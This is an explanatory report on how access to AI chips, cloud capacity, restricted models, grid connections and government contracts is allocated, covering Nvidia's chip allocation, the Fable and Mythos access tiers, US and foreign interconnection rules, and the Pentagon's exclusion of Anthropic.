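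In February that year, Huang told analysts that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and that it made little sense to send them to a data centre that wasn't ready. The same year, CNBC obtained Nvidia emails about 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, which Musk had redirected to X, his social media company. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the swap put idle chips to use. It also suggests that a buyer with several companies can use one company's place in the queue to supply another.

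The export licensing rule also limits Nvidia's choices, because its sales to China mustn't delay American orders.

Rivals have made a more serious allegation. Jonathan Ross, then the chief executive of the chip start-up Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had an obvious interest in saying so. But the fear is plausible, since Nvidia could blame almost any delay on the shortage, and a customer would have trouble proving otherwise. (Ross joined Nvidia after it licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.)

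Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies. Officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. They were also asking whether customers who bought only from Nvidia, or bought its complete systems, got better prices and earlier supply. Nvidia said that it had not received a subpoena, that it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them. In its annual report that February, Nvidia had disclosed that regulators in the EU, Britain and China had asked about its efforts to allocate supply.

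An investigation doesn't establish that Nvidia did any of this. Google and Amazon design competing chips and are still among Nvidia's largest customers, which is some evidence against the broadest version of the charge. If Nvidia punishes disloyalty, it presumably targets buyers it can do without. Investigators could test this by comparing delivery times for customers who had also bought AMD chips with those for similar customers who hadn't. The customers compared would need to have ordered on similar dates and had their data centres ready, and the comparison would require Nvidia's records, which outsiders don't have.

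### Cloud capacity

Google told Meta around March 2026 that it couldn't supply as much access to its Gemini models as Meta wanted to buy, according to a *Financial Times* report in June. Meta had to delay some internal AI projects and told staff to sparingly use tokens, the units of text by which companies measure AI use. Other customers also got less than they asked for, but Meta was affected most because it wanted so much. The report relied on unnamed people, and GDN Online noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify it.

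There is good independent evidence that Google was short of capacity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that "we are compute-constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $8,400 a month for each GPU, or $11.50 an hour, and Google is unlikely to have agreed to it if it had enough machines of its own. Demand kept growing, and Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had risen 82% in a year.

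The shortage explains why some demand went unmet, but Google still had to choose between Meta, its other customers and its own products. Google competes with Meta in both advertising and AI, though the reporting contains no evidence that this rivalry played a part. Meta's huge demand is enough to explain the decision, because even cutting every order by the same percentage would have taken the most from the largest order.

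Microsoft has been more open about its order of priority. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that new capacity went first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to its research teams, and that Azure cloud customers got what remained. She added that Azure would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39% if it had received all the GPUs that arrived in the previous two quarters. So Microsoft gave up some cloud revenue to supply its own software. A cloud customer that competes with Copilot gets new capacity only after Copilot does, even if Microsoft doesn't intend to harm it.

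Meta could replace Gemini more easily than most customers could. It had used Gemini for work such as removing harmful posts and scams because Gemini was better than its own Llama models. After the cap, it moved more of this work to Muse Spark, its own newer model. Meta had already planned to rely less on outside suppliers, and The Next Web judges that the restrictions sped this up. A smaller company facing the same cap would probably have had to rent from another cloud with the same shortage.

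### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block or limit certain work in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos and show that they do legitimate work in one of those fields. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

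Shevlane (2022) named this kind of arrangement in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it without letting them copy it. The developer can then decide who uses the model and for what, watch for misuse, and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous.

Access to the Mythos line has widened. In April only about 40 organisations had access to the first version, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Security teams can now apply to a standing programme with three levels (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*).

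| Level | Who it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams and individual researchers | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team | Firms and in-house teams that test systems by attacking them | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Teams that attack-test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for the Defense level, and must prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs independent evidence of its work, such as accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without this can apply with its business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference, among other things. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. It can also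 narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI had a similar concern but gave more people access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it describes as based on identity and trust, had three levels for GPT-5.5. Everyone got the standard model. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that blocked less of their work. A specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attack testing and required stronger checks on the user and the account.

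### Capacity, safety or competition

A company may refuse access to a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, fears misuse or wants to hold back a rival. It can truthfully cite one reason while also benefiting from another. OpenAI limited access to GPT-3, its 2020 model, to approved users, and Shevlane thinks it did so both for commercial reasons and out of fear of misuse.

The Fable and Mythos split looks like a safety measure. Both are the same model at the same price, so a question presumably takes about as much computing power on either, and moving a customer from Mythos to Fable would save Anthropic none. The restriction also depends on the kind of work, not the amount. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. It would be odd for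 Anthropic to keep its best model from ordinary customers for commercial reasons and still sell them one that does nearly as well on tasks where the safeguards don't step in.

The reason for the earliest restrictions is less clear. When only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. But a chip shortage would also have been a reason to keep the number small, and Axios reports that Anthropic has faced limited compute. The November release is better evidence of why access is restricted, because the safeguarded version is open to everyone.

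In July, Anthropic imposed a different set of limits, citing capacity. It included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions with only about half the usual usage limits, and subscribers on cheaper plans had to pay through usage credits. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reports that the company attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. The limits fit a shortage well, since they applied to all kinds of work and customers could pay for more usage.

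The same model had already become unavailable in June for another reason. The Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over security concerns, days after their release. Later that month it let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos, initially for a set of American organisations (Wingrove and Metz (2026)). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide about two weeks after the controls began (Bove (2026)). A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken requests to fix problems seriously enough, and that it had said its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Under either account, access depended on the government, because it ended when the controls began and resumed as they eased.

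Competitive refusals are the hardest to identify, because companies seldom admit to them. Anthropic came close in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Both reasons may have been true, but the shortage affected every customer, and Anthropic cut access for one that a rival was reportedly about to buy.

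Some safeguards serve safety and a supplier's competitive interests equally well. Fable 5's filters covered dangerous requests and attempts to extract or replicate the model's abilities. Someone who copied the model could leave out its safeguards, which is why Shevlane considers controls on reproduction necessary, but the copy could also take customers from Anthropic. Such a filter is therefore weak evidence of which concern came first.

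A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's rules for security companies that want to build products on Mythos. They can apply to offer services in which their own staff operate the model, or defensive products whose users can't direct it. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves, and it has a good safety reason, since it hasn't vetted those customers. But its own product, Claude Security, already runs on Mythos 5.2. The safety explanation is convincing if Anthropic imposes the same limits on Claude Security's users. If it gives them more freedom than a competitor could offer, the rule also protects its own product.

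## Permission to connect data centres to the power grid

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in, because it was short of finished buildings close to power. A data centre can't draw power until a utility connects it, and the utility first has to confirm that the local grid can carry the load, so offering to pay more for electricity doesn't solve this problem.

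In most of the United States, a data centre developer asks a local utility for a connection, under rules that state and federal regulators oversee. Ireland's regulator requires new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. Singapore's government holds a competition for the right to build.

### From application to energisation

Suppose a developer plans a 300-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ohio. PJM, the largest American grid operator, runs the high-voltage network across 13 states, including Ohio. It doesn't own the wires, so the developer applies to the local utility that does.

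| Step | Who decides | Where time is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Application and deposit | Local utility | Incomplete or duplicate requests |
| Grid study | Local utility, with checks by the grid operator | Waiting behind earlier requests, repeating studies after withdrawals |
| Upgrades | Utility plans them, state and local authorities permit them | Permits, equipment, construction |
| Connection agreement | Utility and developer, under state rules on retail supply | Negotiating who pays if the project shrinks |
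| Energisation (switching on the power) | Utility and grid operator | Unfinished upgrades, tests, too little generation |

In the grid study, engineers add the data centre to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including on the hottest days and after another line has failed. If so, they work out what the utility has to build.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, criticised how PJM and its utilities handle these studies. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), utilities have their own procedures, and PJM's official rules contain no study process specifically for large loads. FERC was concerned that this leads to disputes over delays and costs and does little to deter speculative or duplicate requests. FERC wants each study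 to take 60 to 90 days.

FERC pointed to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, as a better example. An SPP applicant pays a non-refundable fee of $10,000 and a study deposit of $100,000. A more detailed electrical study requires another $200,000, and the local utility can ask for $25,000. The total of $335,000 is trivial for a company building a data centre that costs billions, but filing twenty requests in the hope that one succeeds becomes expensive.

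Upgrades can take years longer than studies, especially if they include a new transmission line. They can also be expensive. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity supplier, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts (GW) of growth in one part of PJM, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment. That is $1.2 million per MW, or $360 million for a 300 MW data centre, though the cost varies a lot between sites. PJM charges the cost of local upgrades to the utility's whole zone, so households and other businesses may pay for part of them. FERC wants agreements that prevent this, especially when the utility builds an upgrade and the data centre then uses less power than it promised.

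Some conditions still apply after a data centre is connected. SPP requires large loads to send it live data on their electricity use and to let grid operators disconnect them remotely. These loads can't normally change their demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 300 MW data centre needs at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full power.

### The separate queue for power plants

Most published figures on "the queue" are for new power plants, which also need permission to connect. These include the five-year wait and 2,600 GW backlog that Akimitsu gives.

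The backlog has since shrunk. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of generation and storage seeking a connection in figures published on 1 July 2026, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The wait from request to operation was still more than five years. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking service Interconnection.fyi, found 1,919 GW in mid-2026 and a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of the year. Most of the plants in the queue will probably never be built. Of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

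Nobody has comparable national figures for data centres, partly because some regions don't keep a single list. PJM, for example, has no queue for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities tell PJM which large customers they expect, and PJM judges how likely these projects are before including them in its demand forecast.

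Texas keeps a list of requests to draw power from its grid. Clean Power Press (2026), a small trade site, reported that these requests totalled 226 GW in June 2026, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, with data centres making up about 77%. The whole Texas grid has never supplied much more than 85 GW at once, so most of these requests can't be met any time soon. Many are probably duplicate or speculative.

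The two queues affect each other because a data centre with a finished connection still needs power plants to supply it. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and attributes 30 GW of that to data centres. If those plants are late, the utility may have to delay new customers even where the local lines have spare capacity.

### How one speculative request delays a ready project

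Suppose a substation can supply another 300 MW. Developer A asks for 250 MW, and developer B asks for 200 MW the next day. B has land and financing, while A has neither and hopes to sell its place in the queue to a bigger company. The utility studies requests in order of arrival and spends six months on each. If a site needs no upgrade, connecting it takes another 12 months.

Without A, B would have power after 18 months. With A ahead of it, this happens instead:

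- **Month 6:** The utility finishes A's study and reserves 250 MW.
- **Month 12:** It finishes B's study. Only 50 MW is left, so B would have to wait four years for a new line.
- **Month 18:** A gives up, and the utility starts B's study again.
- **Month 24:** The new study shows that B needs no upgrade.
- **Month 36:** B gets power.

A has delayed B by 18 months without building anything. If B had agreed in month 12 to pay for the new line, it might also have paid for a line nobody needed.

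Suppose the study fee is $100,000 and A has a 10% chance of selling its place for $5 million. Applying is then worth $500,000 on average, so A applies. The utility could also demand a deposit of $10,000 per MW, or $2.5 million for A. If the utility returns the deposit when A withdraws, A loses only the interest, about $300,000 over 18 months at 8% a year. With the fee, A's costs are $400,000, so applying is still worthwhile.

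The result changes if A forfeits its deposit by withdrawing. A then expects to lose 90% of $2.5 million, or $2.25 million, for a chance worth $500,000, so it stays away. B has to deposit $2 million, but it expects to build and get the money back. A deposit therefore deters speculators mainly when they can lose it by withdrawing.

A readiness test could move B to the front of the queue without a large deposit. If the utility studies only projects that control their land, it starts with B, and B has power in month 18. But A could pass a weak version of this test by buying a cheap option on a field. The utility can ask for building permits or a signed tenant instead, though some serious developers can't get those until they know when they'll have power.

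### Other ways to order the queue

American grid operators have more experience applying such rules to power plants than to data centres. In 2023, FERC tightened the national rules by raising deposits and making it harder for developers to apply without control of a site. Developers then withdrew 733 GW of proposed plants in 2025. Zhang and Talley (2026) argue in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* that the rules had made scattershot applications too expensive. California's queue fell from 363 to 182 GW, according to Wilson (2026) in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*.

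The rules probably don't explain all of this. Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power in 2025, which would have ended some projects anyway, and Berkeley Lab also mentions market conditions. More than 40% of projects still withdraw after signing a connection agreement. Deposits and readiness tests seem to shorten queues, but there is less evidence so far that the remaining plants open sooner.

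The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because its network there was full. In July 2025 the state regulator approved new terms that require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. AEP Ohio's list of requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. A drop that large suggests that many developers had been asking for power they weren't prepared to pay for, although some of the 17 GW may have been real projects that moved elsewhere.

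Another option is to give priority to chosen uses. Since 2024, the Dutch regulator has let network companies put hospitals, the police and housing ahead of other customers. In the United States, SPP has a fast track for power plants that it needs for reliability. The fast track had 36 active requests for about 13.3 GW, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Priority can get the most useful projects built first, but someone has to decide which projects those are, and the others wait longer.

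Grid operators can also connect a data centre early if it accepts interruptions. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it usually has spare capacity. Since July 2026, SPP has offered large loads a service that uses this capacity until enough generation and wires are ready for a normal connection. A customer can stay on the service for up to seven years.

Suppose a data centre can have an interruptible connection now or a normal one in three years. If interruptions average 100 hours a year, the interruptible connection lets it run for all but 12.5 days of those three years. Most developers would take the interruptible connection. The main risk is that SPP supplies the power only as available, so nobody can guarantee that interruptions will average 100 hours a year rather than 1,000.

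A developer can also bring its own power plant. SPP has a separate, faster study for a plant that serves only one large load and is no more than two substations away from it. This option helps with the shortage of power plants as well as the shortage of wires, but only developers who can get a plant can use it.

### The US federal proceeding

On 23 October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads, generally defined in the proposal as those above 20 MW. According to FERC's summary, the proposal included the possibility of 60-day studies for customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. It also raised the question of whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

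On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than adopt a national rule itself. It gave them 60 days to do so, with up to 90 more on request to prepare new rules, and 30 days to report on how they would ensure enough generation. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW for new sites that connect at more than 69 kilovolts. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty" rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

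The orders cover only regions with one of these operators. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC left the original proceeding open for possible action in other regions.

FERC's powers are limited too. It claims exclusive authority over how operators and utilities study the effect of large loads on interstate transmission, but states still decide where a data centre can go, who may sell it electricity and on what retail terms. PJM planned to cut power to large loads during shortages if they hadn't brought matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

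PJM's independent market monitor had proposed going further, with a queue that would keep large loads off the grid until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. In a complaint, it asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse these loads. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

PJM filed a new plan on 16 November. It would study power plants and large loads together in one year, down from two, and ask for money and evidence of readiness earlier (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Other grid operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers' own generation and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Five of the six grid operators had filed by 19 November (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load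 Integration*, 2026). FERC now has to decide whether to accept the plans.

Some large customers dislike PJM's combined queue. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that it would slow down both power plants and data centres. This could well happen if a power plant withdraws late and PJM has to repeat the study for nearby data centres. PJM's one-year timeline is also several times longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind in June.

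### Texas, Ireland and Singapore

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT and largely outside FERC's authority. Ireland and Singapore have much smaller grids, where a few data centres can noticeably change national demand.

| Regime | What it covers | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal proceeding | Loads over 20 MW in the 2025 proposal, 50 MW or more in the PJM order | Still to be settled | Operators' plans before FERC |
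| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Loads of 75 MW or more | Study fee, control of the site, power cuts in emergencies | Law since June 2025 |
| Irish connection policy | Generation rule for new data centres of 10 MVA or more | Own generation or storage, renewable electricity | Regulator's decision of December 2025 |
| Singapore's second call | At least 200 MW in total | Efficiency, green energy, economic benefit | Applications closed in March 2026 |

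(MVA stands for megavolt-amperes, which are roughly the same as megawatts here.)

Texas Senate Bill 6 is mostly meant to identify which connection requests are real. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and prove that it controls the site. It must also disclose any similar request it is making elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one. The state's Public Utility Commission sets the detailed standards and can lower the 75 MW threshold. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in an emergency, before or alongside ordinary customers.

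The law also lets the commission set conditions when a large load is sited beside an existing power plant. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* describes the first real test, a 260 MW AI data centre behind a 265.5 MW wind farm. The commission approved it with six conditions. The most contentious requires the data centre to cut its demand within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. This condition makes sense because a wind farm usually produces well below its maximum, and the data centre would then need power from the grid.

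Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to consider whether an applicant was in an area where the grid was crowded, could generate its own power and could reduce its demand. This amounted to a moratorium in the Dublin area, since the national grid operator didn't expect to offer new data centres connections there until about 2028.

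The policy of December 2025 allows new data centres to connect again, subject to conditions. A new data centre of 10 MVA or more must provide generation or storage on or near its site to match the capacity it requests, and that equipment must take part in the electricity market. The policy also expects data centres to cover at least 80% of their annual demand with new Irish renewable electricity after a six-year transition.

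Singapore stopped approving most new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 through a competition. More than 20 applicants entered, and in 2023 the government awarded a total of about 80 MW to Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. It opened a second call in December 2025 for at least 200 MW. Applicants must meet a strict efficiency standard and get at least half their power from approved green sources. The government also compares what they offer Singapore's economy.

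### Ways round the queue

Some developers generate their own power from gas. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran its data centre partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection. The turbines still needed an air-pollution permit, and local groups objected that xAI was already running some without one. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Developers who use on-site gas therefore need permission from an environmental regulator instead of the utility, which may or may not be quicker.

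It also puts the developer in the years-long queue for turbines, alongside power companies that want them too. The capacity of gas plants waiting for a US grid connection rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reported that developers planned to complete only 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026. At that rate, building all 305 GW would take 48 years. Each large turbine a data centre buys leaves one fewer for power companies to use on the grid, at least until manufacturers expand production. Smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries are easier to get, though batteries only store power and small engines usually cost more to run.

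Ireland's policy similarly moves applicants from the queue for a grid connection to the queue for gas turbines. A data centre that has promised to match its demand with its own gas plant can't open on time if the turbines arrive late.

A company can also take over a site that already has power. Core Scientific, which mined bitcoin, agreed in 2024 to host about 200 MW of computing for the cloud company CoreWeave. The owner of an existing connection can charge a great deal for it as long as new ones take years.

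Relocation works well for a company that hasn't started building. After Singapore's pause, many developers built just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and some of them now face the American chip rule of November 2026. Local bans seem to have a similar effect. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, but a developer could still apply to the next county.

Moving work between finished data centres is harder. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised. Running models for users is somewhat easier to move, and batch jobs without a deadline are the easiest to move or postpone. A data centre with many batch jobs can therefore accept interruptions more easily than one that answers users' questions. A training run can save its progress and stop, but this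 leaves expensive chips idle.

Data centres with backup generators can keep working while they are off the grid, but this flexibility helps the grid only if the operator knows when they will switch. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres in PJM suddenly moved to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the network, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The drop in demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern United States, and PJM has now proposed rules to keep data centres connected during such disturbances.

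### Leverage or congestion

Singapore deliberately uses permission to connect as leverage. It decides how much capacity to release, compares the applicants and gets commitments in return. Companies accept this because they value being in Singapore, but Singapore can ask only so much of them when they could build in Johor instead. A company that only wants cheap space for training has little reason to compete for Singapore's capacity.

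Ireland's policy began because the grid around Dublin was full and the regulator needed a way to refuse new connections. The newer policy also requires data centres to help pay for a cleaner and more secure electricity system, which the grid companies might otherwise have had to arrange themselves. The renewable condition is hard to explain as congestion management alone, because it does little to relieve an overloaded line in Dublin.

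In the United States, congestion explains most of the delay in connecting data centres to the grid. Federal and Texan officials want data centres to connect faster, and FERC must prevent undue discrimination between customers. It rejected PJM's attempt to treat some large loads worse than others and refused to establish PJM's authority to turn them away. A utility that openly favoured one AI developer over another would have trouble defending this, but one that quietly worked faster for its preferred customer might go unpunished.

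When the grid is congested, the developers most likely to get power are those who applied early, can afford deposits and turbines, and have several possible sites. A large cloud company can apply in five states and build wherever it is approved first. If it withdraws the other four requests late, it may unintentionally delay smaller rivals. Rules against duplicate requests, like the one in Texas, could therefore matter as much for competition as for the grid.

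All four regimes set conditions about electricity, and Singapore's also cover economic benefit. None makes a connection depend on which models a company trains or how safely it trains them. But grid operators, unlike chip exporters, can cut a customer off after the data centre is running. SPP already requires the equipment needed to do this remotely. FERC approved that requirement to keep the grid reliable, so a government would probably need a new law to use remote disconnection for another purpose.

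## Government purchasing and publicly funded computing

A government that buys from AI companies can set conditions for them, even if it supplies none of their chips or electricity. It can also award time on its own supercomputers, so a university or start-up that can't afford enough computing power may get some for free.

### How a buyer sets conditions

An AI developer that wants to sell a model to the US military needs security certification and must meet eligibility rules, which can exclude sellers because of their nationality, ownership or past misconduct. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 its model, Claude, also received the government's highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work.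 A rival without these approvals can't quickly take over that work, even if it has a better model.

The contract then sets out how the customer may use the product. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A developer that accepts this clause can't forbid a use that the law allows.

Officials can also exclude a seller. Under ordinary procurement rules, contractors generally can't give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for an off-the-shelf product. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) allows orders that reach further down the supply chain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a contractor that has used an excluded product in its government work must report this within three business days. It then has ten business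 days to report how it is fixing the problem, though it can request waivers for individual programmes.

Under these rules, a company can lose business from customers that have never had a complaint about it. For example, a defence contractor that writes software with Claude might have to switch to another model even though Anthropic isn't a party to the contract.

### One company's figures

Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of that, so losing it would hardly have affected Anthropic's ability to buy computing power.

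An exclusion that spread to other customers would have cost Anthropic much more. The company told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate, but the government didn't rebut it.

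The Pentagon would have far more leverage over a start-up that earned most of its money from defence work, because the company might not survive long enough to win in court.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. It agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

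The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

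Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic suggested that the incident Michael cited was a misunderstanding. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

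Anthropic's case seems strongest on reliability, since a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. On surveillance, it was partly objecting to what the law permits, which is normally for Congress to decide. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to worry, because it is hard to plan an operation around a tool whose supplier might dispute the terms halfway through. But the Pentagon could have avoided that problem by buying from someone else.

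### From an ultimatum to an exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

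Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, FASCSA and an older provision called section 3252.

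| Government action | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | District court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | District court found it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | District court set it aside |
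| FASCSA exclusion | Claude from Pentagon information systems, including use by contractors | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post was potentially the most damaging of the four. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and they invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Read literally, the post would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. If they had chosen the military, the Pentagon would have controlled access to chips it didn't own, and Anthropic would have lost much of the computing it needs to train and run its models. Replacing that during a shortage could have taken years.

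The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban. It also acknowledged that military contractors could use Anthropic's products in their commercial work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. But the threat had already persuaded some customers to look elsewhere before a court stepped in. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

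### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review FASCSA exclusions. Anthropic challenged the other measures in a district court in California.

Judge Rita Lin of the district court temporarily blocked those measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this risk is limited to covert acts and doesn't include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond.

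Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The government later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. There was also unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version first.

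Lin didn't require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). FASCSA's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

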